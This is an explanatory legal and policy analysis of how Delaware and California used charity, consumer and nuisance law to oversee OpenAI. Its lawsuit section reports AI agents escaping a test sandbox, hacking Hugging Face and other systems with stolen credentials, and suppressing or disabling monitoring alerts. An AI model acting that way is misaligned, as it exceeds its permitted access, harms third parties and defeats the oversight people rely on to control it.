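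The claim that OpenAI removed safety from its mission relies on Gioino (2026), *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, and concerns only the wording of the nonprofit's tax forms. Not For Private Gain, also critical of OpenAI, rated the mission commitment as met.

The *Report Card* makes its most serious accusation about executives' investments. It describes a "pattern of self-dealing" and cites three companies:

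- **Cerebras:** OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with this chip company about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares in it.
- **Helion Energy:** Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in this fusion company, and OpenAI has been discussing buying power from it.
- **Sierra:** Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, runs this AI company, which is also an OpenAI partner.

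The *Report Card* says Altman holds stakes totaling more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. These stakes are conflicts of interest, but whether they amount to self-dealing depends on who approved each deal and on what terms, which the *Report Card* does not establish. It also cites a House Oversight Committee investigation and a letter in which ten state attorneys general asked for scrutiny of Altman's dealings. Both show that officials are concerned, but neither is a finding of wrongdoing.

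### The Cerebras contract

EyesOnOpenAI wrote to Bonta about Cerebras on 26 May 2026, according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Bosses Face Sacramento Heat Over Cerebras Chip Ties* (2026). Russell reports that the coalition wanted him to investigate and to make OpenAI hand over documents about the alleged conflicts. It argued that the executives' shares triggered both OpenAI's own disclosure policy and section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which sets out how a charity may approve a deal in which a director has a material financial interest.

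Section 5233 does not fit this case well. Like the notice rule in section 5913, it was written for California's own nonprofits, and OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware. It also covers deals that the charity itself makes, while OpenAI's business buys the computing equipment. Of the people the coalition named, only Altman and D'Angelo are directors. Brockman is an executive, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, has left the company.

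The coalition could make a stronger argument under the memorandum and Delaware law. In paragraph 16, OpenAI promises "robust" conflict-of-interest policies across the organization. If Altman and D'Angelo disclosed their shares and left the decision to directors with no interest in Cerebras, OpenAI would have a good defense, especially because it needs chips from several suppliers. If they took part in the decision, OpenAI might have to prove that the terms were fair. It is not publicly clear which happened, and OpenAI is not known to have answered the letter in detail.

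The coalition also asked Bonta to find out whether OpenAI had withheld information from his office. OpenAI could not have disclosed the contract in October 2025, because the contract came after the memorandum. But negotiations might already have been under way, and the executives may have owned the shares for years. If OpenAI withheld such facts and they were material, Bonta's promise not to object would no longer protect it.

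### The request to reopen the agreement

Three weeks earlier, on 6 May, EyesOnOpenAI had asked Bonta to revisit the whole agreement because of evidence from the Musk trial. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition said that OpenAI's leaders had judged its structure by what they personally stood to gain, and that OpenAI had not fully accounted for the nonprofit's assets. The coalition also questioned whether Microsoft had chosen OpenAI's board, citing text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott.

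The coalition wanted a new valuation, and it wanted Bonta to assess whether the nonprofit's governance protected it against conflicts. He could start such a review without OpenAI's consent. CalMatters reported that he had promised in 2025 to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI.

Changing the exchange itself would be harder. By May 2026 OpenAI had raised another $122 billion, so cancelling the recapitalization would have hurt investors who had no part in the original deal. A judge might prefer a narrower remedy, such as giving the nonprofit more shares. Bonta would first need evidence that OpenAI had withheld something important or that the directors had breached their duties. Embarrassing messages about the board might help show a breach, but they contain little information about the price.

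Bonta has not announced a new valuation or any change to the agreement. By July, his office had told the coalition that it was investigating OpenAI, but it did not publicly connect the investigation to the letters.

### The planned public offering

OpenAI's plan to list its shares made the coalition's request more urgent, because a court will be even less willing to undo the exchange once the public owns OpenAI stock. OpenAI filed for the listing in June 2026 but has since postponed it, which gives Bonta more time to act on a valuation if he wants one.

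The memorandum requires OpenAI to notify the attorney general only if the offering involves one of the four changes in paragraph 19. If the PBC sold shares that could not vote on directors and left its charter's Class N terms unchanged, it could list without telling him in advance, although he could ask about the offering at a quarterly meeting.

EyesOnOpenAI therefore also turned to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July that the commission should "pause or condition" the offering until OpenAI fully disclosed its governance risks. They also worried about the commission's proposal to require less disclosure from the most valuable new companies.

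Investors could sue over a misleading prospectus, so people other than the attorneys general could challenge what OpenAI says about its structure. But securities law protects investors, whose interests can differ from those of the charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI could comply with that law by warning that the nonprofit may put the mission ahead of profit, even if the nonprofit never does. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to go further and confirm that the Safety and Security Committee's contractual rights would remain in force after the listing.

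### Delaware's subpoena

Jennings said in October 2025 that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" for the public. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on 2 November 2026 that her office, the Delaware Department of Justice, had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. This was the office's first publicly known formal step against the company since the closing.

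It is unclear whether Jennings is examining a breach of the 2025 commitments or a violation of some other law. If she is examining the commitments, she could ask what the nonprofit's directors knew before the attack and whether they considered only the mission when they decided how to respond. Bonta does not have to answer those questions to win on public nuisance or unfair competition claims.

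## California's 2026 investigation and lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit and the PBC in San Francisco Superior Court, accusing them of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. Both claims rest on laws that apply to any business in California, whether or not a charity controls it. The claims are unproven, and no court had ruled on them when the case began, IBTimes UK noted in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

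### The attack and the investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents ran on models including GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased model, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. Hundreds of agents escaped a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. The Associated Press reported that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

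Nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the legal dispute is about the company's precautions and whether it described them truthfully.

News of Bonta's formal investigation came out in early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to the Politico report relayed by Shopifreaks. He also said he was watching whether AI companies complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. He did not list charity law, but he was talking about the whole industry, and most AI companies are not controlled by a charity.

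Reports differ on when Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena. IBTimes UK reported October, while the Los Angeles Times reported September, as did The Vanguard USA, citing the office's own chronology. The office announced the subpoena around the start of October, so it probably served it in the last days of September and some reporters used the announcement date. Bonta sued about seven weeks later.

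### What Bonta alleges

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta says OpenAI knew its models could be deceptive and destructive, but trained and tested them without the safeguards it puts on public versions. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were using other people's computers. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta treats that delay as evidence that nobody was watching the tests closely enough.

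He also alleges that agents got into software repositories, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information, and that they broke into OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator-level access. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that one of the government incidents was an agent's hack of an Australian health statistics portal in June. That attack would help Bonta show that OpenAI should have foreseen the one in July, but only if OpenAI knew or should have known about the June attack before the July tests. According to the complaint, OpenAI and others identified the similar attacks after the Hugging Face incident, which makes it harder to prove that OpenAI actually knew about the June attack in time.

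According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a statement quoted by CBS News, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Some of the others could have been much less serious, such as an agent ignoring an instruction but never leaving the test environment. OpenAI says it has not identified another incident as severe as Hugging Face, Myrow reported. Outsiders can't tell how many of the incidents harmed anyone without a description of each, and Bonta complains that OpenAI has refused to give his office that detail.

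### Unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Despite its name, the law can apply even if no competitor was harmed. Bonta uses it to challenge both the hacking and OpenAI's statements about safety.

The hacking part of the case is fairly straightforward if OpenAI is legally responsible for its agents' actions, because entering someone else's computer system without permission is generally illegal. OpenAI could argue that hacking laws usually require intent and that it never intended the agents to leave the test. Bonta may not need to prove a crime, since the law also covers unfair practices, and he can argue that exposing other companies to dangerous tests is unfair.

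His case on OpenAI's statements depends on exactly what the company promised. He says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and with constant oversight, but that it broke its own internal policies. According to the Associated Press, he also cites OpenAI's finding, reported in early October, that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

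OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Bonta can cite those warnings to show that OpenAI knew the danger, and OpenAI can respond that it never hid the danger from its customers. That response is weaker where OpenAI made specific claims about its own safeguards, because no one could learn from a general warning about AI that a particular test environment is insecure.

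### Public nuisance

Section 3494 of the Civil Code, the other law cited on the complaint's first page, allows public officials to have a public nuisance stopped. According to IBTimes UK, Bonta argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. In its press release announcing the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office says that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

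A public nuisance is usually something like pollution or a blocked road, which affects everyone in an area. OpenAI could argue that its agents injured a few identifiable organizations, which can sue for themselves, and that a risk of future attacks on hospitals or power grids is too speculative. Bonta responds that the agents could have reached almost any computer connected to the internet. He also cites a warning by current and former OpenAI employees that fast progress in AI could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control. The Hugging Face attack makes this risk more than theoretical, but a judge would still have to decide how likely and widespread the danger is now that OpenAI has changed its safeguards.

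### What California wants from the court

According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Bonta asks the judge to order OpenAI to stop the conduct and repay money people lost because of it, and to order each defendant to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the practices. Engadget reported that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments.

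The penalties could be trivial for the PBC, which was worth $1.25 trillion that month. They would total $400,000 if each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation and both defendants were liable. They could total far more if the judge counted each misleading statement, or each customer who saw one, as a separate violation. Profits are also hard to calculate because OpenAI doesn't sell its tests, so Bonta would have to show how much it earned or saved by running them unsafely.

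Any penalty on the nonprofit would come out of charitable assets, which Bonta is supposed to protect. A large award against the PBC would also reduce the value of the nonprofit's stock in it. Both effects give him a reason to care more about the injunction than the money.

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the suit could lead a judge to order better monitoring and other safeguards, and that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow pointed out that the public might not learn much if the two sides settle before trial.

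Discovery matters because Bonta says OpenAI frustrated his investigation, despite his subpoenas and its duty under the memorandum to share information. In the complaint, his office says OpenAI produced a few dozen external messages, which described only selected incidents at a high level. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can give briefings without handing over its internal records. Seven weeks is a short time to review records of more than 80 incidents, although it is long enough to provide a list of them.

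### Why Bonta did not sue as a charity regulator

In October 2025, Bonta said he had negotiated concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Thirteen months later, he wrote in his newsletter that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety" (quoted in Reuters, *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*). If he is right, OpenAI may have broken its agreement with him as well as the law.

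But neither of his two claims is for breach of the memorandum or of the Supervision Act. The complaint's first page cites no charity law, and its opening allegations do not mention the memorandum or the Safety and Security Committee. The memorandum could still serve as background or as evidence of what OpenAI said about safety. The table compares the two claims he chose with two he could have considered.

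| Legal basis | Who can be sued | What Bonta would have to show | What he could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law | The nonprofit and the PBC | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | An injunction, money for victims, profits, civil penalties |
| Public nuisance | The nonprofit and the PBC | Harm or danger to a community that outweighs the conduct's value | An order to end the nuisance |
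| The memorandum | The nonprofit, its only OpenAI party | A breach of a particular term | Probably an order to comply; the memorandum sets no penalty |
| Charity law | The nonprofit and its directors | A breach of the directors' duties or misuse of charitable assets | An order to comply or to return assets |

Bonta is not known to have explained why he chose consumer and nuisance claims over a charity case, so his reasons can only be inferred. The simplest explanation is that consumer and nuisance law apply directly to the PBC, while the memorandum binds only the nonprofit. Unlike the claims he chose, a charity case would also have required evidence of what the nonprofit's directors knew before the attack.

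The memorandum's wording may have been another obstacle, because the committee's express power to halt releases does not clearly extend to tests. Bonta could have relied on the general promise in paragraph 12 to keep reducing risks, but OpenAI would have replied that it had safety measures in July, even if they failed. A claim about the directors' duties would also have led to a dispute over Delaware law, which he can avoid by suing under California statutes.

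The reasons may not have been only legal. If Bonta had argued that OpenAI misled him in 2025, he would have had to explain why his office accepted what it was told, which could have been embarrassing. There is no direct evidence that this affected his decision.

Elizabeth Kim, who signed the memorandum for the state, is not among the eight lawyers listed under Bonta's name on the complaint, which is weak evidence that a different part of the office ran this case. Bonta has not given up the charity claims and could still add them if discovery shows that the directors ignored a known danger.

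### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said Bonta appeared "to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since July the company had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organizations and created a framework for disclosing similar behavior by its models. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised tighter controls on agents and more isolated test environments.

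Some evidence supports Pusateri's claim that the problem is industry-wide. METR, which investigated the attack, has told Congress that many leading AI companies mainly use other AI systems to monitor models under test, or restrain them with written instructions (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The Vanguard USA reported that the AI company Cohere had caught an Alibaba model trying to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

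A company can't usually escape liability by showing that its competitors do the same thing, but doing so could help OpenAI show that it took the precautions that were normal at the time. The argument also helps Bonta, because if every major lab knew that agents could escape, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. The attack was also unusually large, involving about 700 agents according to IBTimes UK.

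The new safeguards matter most to the injunction. A judge has less reason to order OpenAI to build secure test environments if the company has already built them. Bonta would need to show that the danger continues, and the agents that could switch off monitoring are his best publicly known evidence. OpenAI might answer that it discovered and reported that problem itself, as a working safety program should. The discovery could help Bonta more if those agents evaded the safeguards OpenAI added after July, rather than only the older ones.

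### Other states and the federal government

Fifteen other states, including Pennsylvania, have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday also wanted more transparency from the company. His office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, but the agents escaped from an internal test. That difference could matter in court because laws on defective products are a better fit for a model that customers can use than for one still in a laboratory.

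The demand to preserve records makes it riskier for OpenAI to delete evidence that the states might want later. In mid-November, Myrow still described the demand only as something that might lead to further action. The group is not known to have sued over the attack.

Florida sued over ChatGPT a month before the attack, so its original complaint could not have covered the attack. Like Bonta, the Florida Attorney General's Office named both the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC as defendants. No court is known to have granted Florida an injunction over the attack. The eight states that sued in October also based their cases on ChatGPT's alleged harm to users. Delaware's subpoena of early November, however, concerns the attack.

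The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection and antitrust law, is investigating the AI industry as a whole. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, though Myrow described it as a response to the attack. Myrow warned that such investigations can take years, and thought California had an advantage because OpenAI is based there. If a San Francisco judge orders OpenAI to change how it tests its models, other AI companies in the state will have reason to expect the same.

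## Charity law as a means of AI safety oversight

Jennings and Bonta used their role as charity supervisors to influence how OpenAI makes safety decisions. In a statement published by Delaware News (2025), Jennings said that both offices have a continuing duty to hold OpenAI to its responsibilities, "including and especially safety". The table compares what they achieved in each episode.

| Episode | Source of leverage | What the offices obtained | Can a court enforce it? |
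|---|---|---|---|
| First plan, December 2024 to May 2025 | A possible lawsuit that could outlast the investors' deadlines | OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control | Yes, through the later terms on control |
| Child safety, September 2025 | The pending decision on the recapitalization | Meetings with senior executives and one sentence about risks to teenagers | Only in an extreme case, because the sentence sets no standard |
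| Price, October 2025 | Delaware's fairness test and the bank that advised Jennings | Free services for the nonprofit and a representation that the exchange was fair; any effect on the 26% stake is unknown | The services, yes; the price would be hard to reopen unless OpenAI withheld material facts |
| Control, October 2025 | The possible lawsuit | The nonprofit's sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, its consent rights, and notice of major changes | Yes, but the nonprofit can give up the stock that carries most of these rights |
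| Safety and Security Committee, October 2025 | The possible lawsuit | A safety-only duty for directors and a power to halt releases | Yes, though most of the evidence is private and the power over internal tests is unclear |
| Hugging Face attack, July to November 2026 | Subpoenas and laws that apply to any business | No court order or new commitment by mid-November 2026 | A court order would be, because OpenAI would risk contempt if it disobeyed |

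The offices did best when they negotiated who would make safety decisions at OpenAI. They had much less success negotiating what those decisions should be, as the sentence about teenagers shows. This is roughly what one would expect, since charity lawyers deal with boards and conflicts of interest far more often than with software tests. After the Hugging Face attack, Bonta turned to laws other than charity law.

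### The case for charity law

California's attorney general could use charity law before the state had any statute on the most advanced AI models. The office said in October 2025 that its investigation had lasted a year and a half, which puts the start around April 2024. Governor Newsom did not sign SB 53, the state's law on those models, until 29 September 2025, a month before the non-objection. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

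Charity law may also be harder for Congress to override than state laws about AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws but dropped it that July, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A ban on AI rules would probably not affect charity law, because the same duties apply to museums and food banks.

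A charity supervisor can also examine internal company decisions that most regulators never see. Bonta can question the nonprofit's directors under oath without waiting for an accident, and the safety-only duty limits what the PBC's directors may consider when making a decision. SB 53 regulates what a developer publishes and reports, and whether it follows its own safety plan, but it does not forbid directors to weigh profit against safety.

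The third advantage is that OpenAI's purpose is legally binding. Its nonprofit can't drop the promise to benefit humanity when the promise becomes expensive, whereas an ordinary company could, as long as it didn't mislead anyone. In May 2025 OpenAI told Bonta that its founders had believed a public charity would be the "most effective vehicle" for the mission. So it is fair for a state to hold OpenAI to a restriction that its founders chose and that helped it attract donations.

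### The case against it

The most serious weakness of charity law is that it covers so few AI companies. No charity controls Google, Meta, xAI or Anthropic, but their models can cause similar accidents. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In September 2026 Bonta told the entertainment news site TheWrap that his office was looking "very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but for Anthropic he has to rely on laws that apply to any business.

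OpenAI's experience could make the group even smaller. *OpenAI's Example Is Lesson for Nonprofit Tandem Entity Formation*, a Bloomberg Law article for practitioners, calls the decision to incorporate as a charity "perhaps regretful". Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation had the opposite worry and told CalMatters that other startups might copy OpenAI to avoid taxes. AI companies seem more likely to avoid charitable status than to copy OpenAI, because a startup that loses money owes little income tax and its founders have now seen two states investigate OpenAI for more than a year.

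The leverage of the attorneys general also depended on timing. They could get concessions without proving anything while the investors' deadlines were running, but after the closing they had to find and prove a breach. A stock market listing could restore some of that leverage, because investors dislike buying into a dispute with a state.

Courts also give directors a lot of freedom in how they pursue broad missions, and OpenAI's mission is unusually open to interpretation. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* points out that experts disagree about what AGI means and whether anyone will ever build it.

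On 27 June 2026, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by agents to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. If the directors had heard and followed that advice, a judge in a charity case would mainly consider whether they had informed themselves and acted in good faith, while a regulator with power over AI testing could examine whether the test was safe.

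An attorney general's office needs engineers to answer that question. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations behind the attack. An investigator would have to know whether they could have run and whether they would have detected anything. Jennings's outside lawyers and bankers were suited to a dispute about control and price, but neither office is known to have hired AI engineers for the review. With a larger budget, the offices could hire them, but they would still have no authority over Google or Anthropic under charity law.

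The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated on behalf of people worldwide, but only voters in their own states can remove them, and both states benefit from OpenAI's presence. People elsewhere have the same interest in the charity's purpose but no say in who enforces it. The best defense of this arrangement is that the law gives the job to nobody else. If the attorneys general had refused to negotiate because they could not represent everyone, OpenAI could have carried out its first plan without concessions, unless a private plaintiff had stopped it.

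### What scholars have argued

Much of the scholarship comes from three specialists in charity and tax law: Ellen Aprill, then at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, and Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz of UCLA. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) uses OpenAI as its case study. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a blog post based on the article, Aprill and colleagues warned that OpenAI's business might put profit ahead of the charity's purpose if OpenAI neglected its legal duties. They thought it "imperative that some government authority remain alert".

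Loui and Horwitz argued in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* that a charity may abandon the purpose governing its assets only in extraordinary circumstances, and that OpenAI faced none. They wanted the nonprofit to receive fair market value, become independent of OpenAI and keep the purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity.

The October 2025 terms best satisfy the last of these demands, because the nonprofit kept its purpose. Outsiders cannot check whether the nonprofit received fair value. The terms are weakest on independence, since nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. OpenAI could answer that complete independence suits a charity selling its business better than one keeping control of it.

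After OpenAI withdrew the first plan in May 2025, the debate moved from whether the nonprofit would keep control to what control meant. Horwitz told Engadget that she wanted to know whether the nonprofit would always appoint the business's directors and whether its own board would choose its successors. Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025) added that the directors of the business will be paid and have a financial reason to maximize profit, no matter who appoints them.

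Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, told Engadget that a majority of ordinary shares would put the nonprofit in charge "at least for a while", but that a special class of stock with the right to elect most directors would be more stable. The Class N stock goes further by letting the nonprofit appoint all the directors. This addresses Dorff's concern about dilution but not Horwitz's concern about who controls the nonprofit, because the nonprofit's directors still elect its board.

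Robert Bartlett of Stanford was more hopeful about the Safety and Security Committee. He had questions about its membership but told CalMatters that the agreement envisioned a "pretty active role" for it. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, thought the committee needed more independence to work well.

Other scholars have asked whether charities should control businesses at all. Eldar and Orberg (2025), in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, place OpenAI in a tradition that is much older in Europe, where charitable foundations control Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Rolex. Those companies show that the arrangement can work for a large business. They are a less useful guide to safety, because a brewery's foundation can do most of its good by giving away dividends, while OpenAI's nonprofit also has to restrain the business it controls.

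*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) is more critical of the arrangements at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it, and the board and Unilever later fought in court. The comparison suggests that, under strong nonprofit control, a body with power over the mission can start an expensive conflict with the company's owners. At OpenAI the opposite danger looks more immediate, because the two boards overlap so much that they may never disagree in public.

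Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts professor who criticized the nonprofit's tax form, sees the agreement as a "test case" for how society oversees organizations that could do both great good and catastrophic harm. In his article in The Conversation, *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, he stressed that the PBC's board decides how to weigh the interests it must consider, although the safety-only duty is an exception.

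### How SB 53 and consumer protection law differ

Most of SB 53's duties apply to developers, whatever their legal form, that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Consumer protection law is broader. The attorneys general's child-safety letter of August 2025 went to 12 companies, including Apple, Anthropic and the small chatbot maker Chai AI, and OpenAI was the only one controlled by a charity.

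**What triggers action.** Charity law applies when directors breach their duties or threaten the purpose, and consumer protection law when a business deceives or mistreats people. Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The definition is narrow. It covers:

- death or injury caused by stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or by loss of control of a model;
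- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to produce such behavior.

The Hugging Face attack is not known to have injured anyone, and TheWrap reported that it did no serious damage, so only the provision on deception could plausibly apply. OpenAI could argue that the agents were in a hacking test and behaved as the test was meant to make them behave. Bonta could reply that OpenAI was testing whether they could break into assigned targets, not whether they could escape from OpenAI. His argument would be easier to make about the agents that suppressed monitoring alerts, because OpenAI had deployed them internally, according to the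 Associated Press.

Lawmakers chose this narrow definition. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists changes to the bill that limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. That limit is odd for a law about catastrophic risk, because a near miss can be the best warning of a catastrophe. But a broader definition might have overwhelmed a disaster agency with reports of minor errors.

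A large developer must publish a safety framework, and a report on its risk assessments with each new model. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Those summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so the public cannot see them, but the office must publish anonymized totals each year from 2027. The agreement with Bonta likewise requires a public annual report but keeps the quarterly meetings private. Consumer protection law requires no regular safety reports, so the state has to get its evidence through subpoenas and lawsuits.

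SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety risks. Developers may not punish them for telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. California Attorney General Bonta's memorandum has no equivalent term, although he depends heavily on what OpenAI chooses to tell him.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. At $2,500 per violation, 400 violations of the Unfair Competition Law would add up to the same sum. Injunctions matter more to a company of OpenAI's size, and Bonta can seek them under both consumer protection law and charity law. Charity law has the harshest remedies, because a judge can remove directors or order the return of assets.

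SB 53 has not yet proved stronger than charity law in practice. In February 2026 the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law asks companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". Bonta's office replied that it was committed to enforcing state law. The office is not known to have sued OpenAI for penalties under SB 53, and neither claim in its November lawsuit is under that statute. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI argued that the rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

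Bonta can use both laws because SB 53 leaves a developer's other legal duties in place. OpenAI could therefore face a penalty for breaking its published framework and a charity case over the same decision. Using both would be useful if the framework showed what OpenAI had promised and the nonprofit's minutes showed why its directors allowed the company to break that promise.

### Proposals to strengthen charity review

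The most ambitious proposal was a California ballot measure that Poornima Ramarao filed on 1 December 2025. Its sponsor was the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, according to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*. The first version would have created a board that could reverse conversions of nonprofits into for-profits since 1 January 2024. Supporters could have argued that this included OpenAI's recapitalization, though OpenAI would have answered that its nonprofit never converted.

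A later version proposed a seven-member Charitable Trust Oversight Board for research and technology charities that change their legal form or transfer significant assets, and for the companies that receive those assets. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026) describes powers that would have filled several gaps in the OpenAI agreement:

- The board could have hired technical experts and written safety rules for technologies such as AI.
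- A charity would have needed a court's approval before giving up control of a for-profit company that held its assets.
- Members of the public could have sued when neither the board nor the attorney general was acting, and kept 25% to 50% of any penalty.
- Penalties would have reached $20 million for evading the measure, and a company that broke its agreement with the state could have owed the full market value of its assets.

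The court approval requirement was the most valuable of these. At present the nonprofit can surrender its Class N stock after giving notice, and Bonta has to sue to stop it. *25-0032A1 (Charitable Assets)*, the text of the measure, would have treated control as a charitable asset, so giving it up without safeguards would count as waste. The largest penalty was much less practical. A judge would hesitate to take everything from a company worth $1.25 trillion, and its employees and investors would suffer for a decision they may not have made.

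The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the measure to cost the state millions to tens of millions of dollars a year, and possibly low hundreds of millions, with fees and penalties covering most of it. It also noted that some provisions might be unconstitutional. The measure never went to voters because its petition failed for lack of signatures, as Hackeling (2026) told county officials on 14 August 2026 in *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26212*. The petition needed 546,651 signatures, according to the California Secretary of State.

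Two other proposed measures would have covered more companies. Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)* describes a commission for AI companies organized as public benefit corporations or nonprofits. These companies would have needed the commission's approval before substantially expanding what their systems could do. Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* describes an independent safety regulator. It would have addressed the worst limitation of charity law because its authority would not have depended on charitable status. Neither measure reached the November 2026 ballot.

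After AB 501 lost its provisions on OpenAI in April 2025, the California legislature's main bill on charity supervision was AB 2221, which would amend the Supervision Act. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2221 (Irwin)* (2026), it would move charities' filings online and treat a registration as in good standing if the attorney general did not process it within ten days. CalMatters lists floor sessions on the bill in both houses on 30 August 2026. The bill would help charities that are waiting for paperwork, but it would not give Bonta any new power over a charity that restructures.

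Some improvements need no new law. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain urged OpenAI to appoint an independent chief executive for the nonprofit, which still had none, and to choose someone who could oversee the PBC as well as give away money. The nonprofit's board could make this appointment at any time, and Bonta could ask about it at his next meeting with OpenAI.
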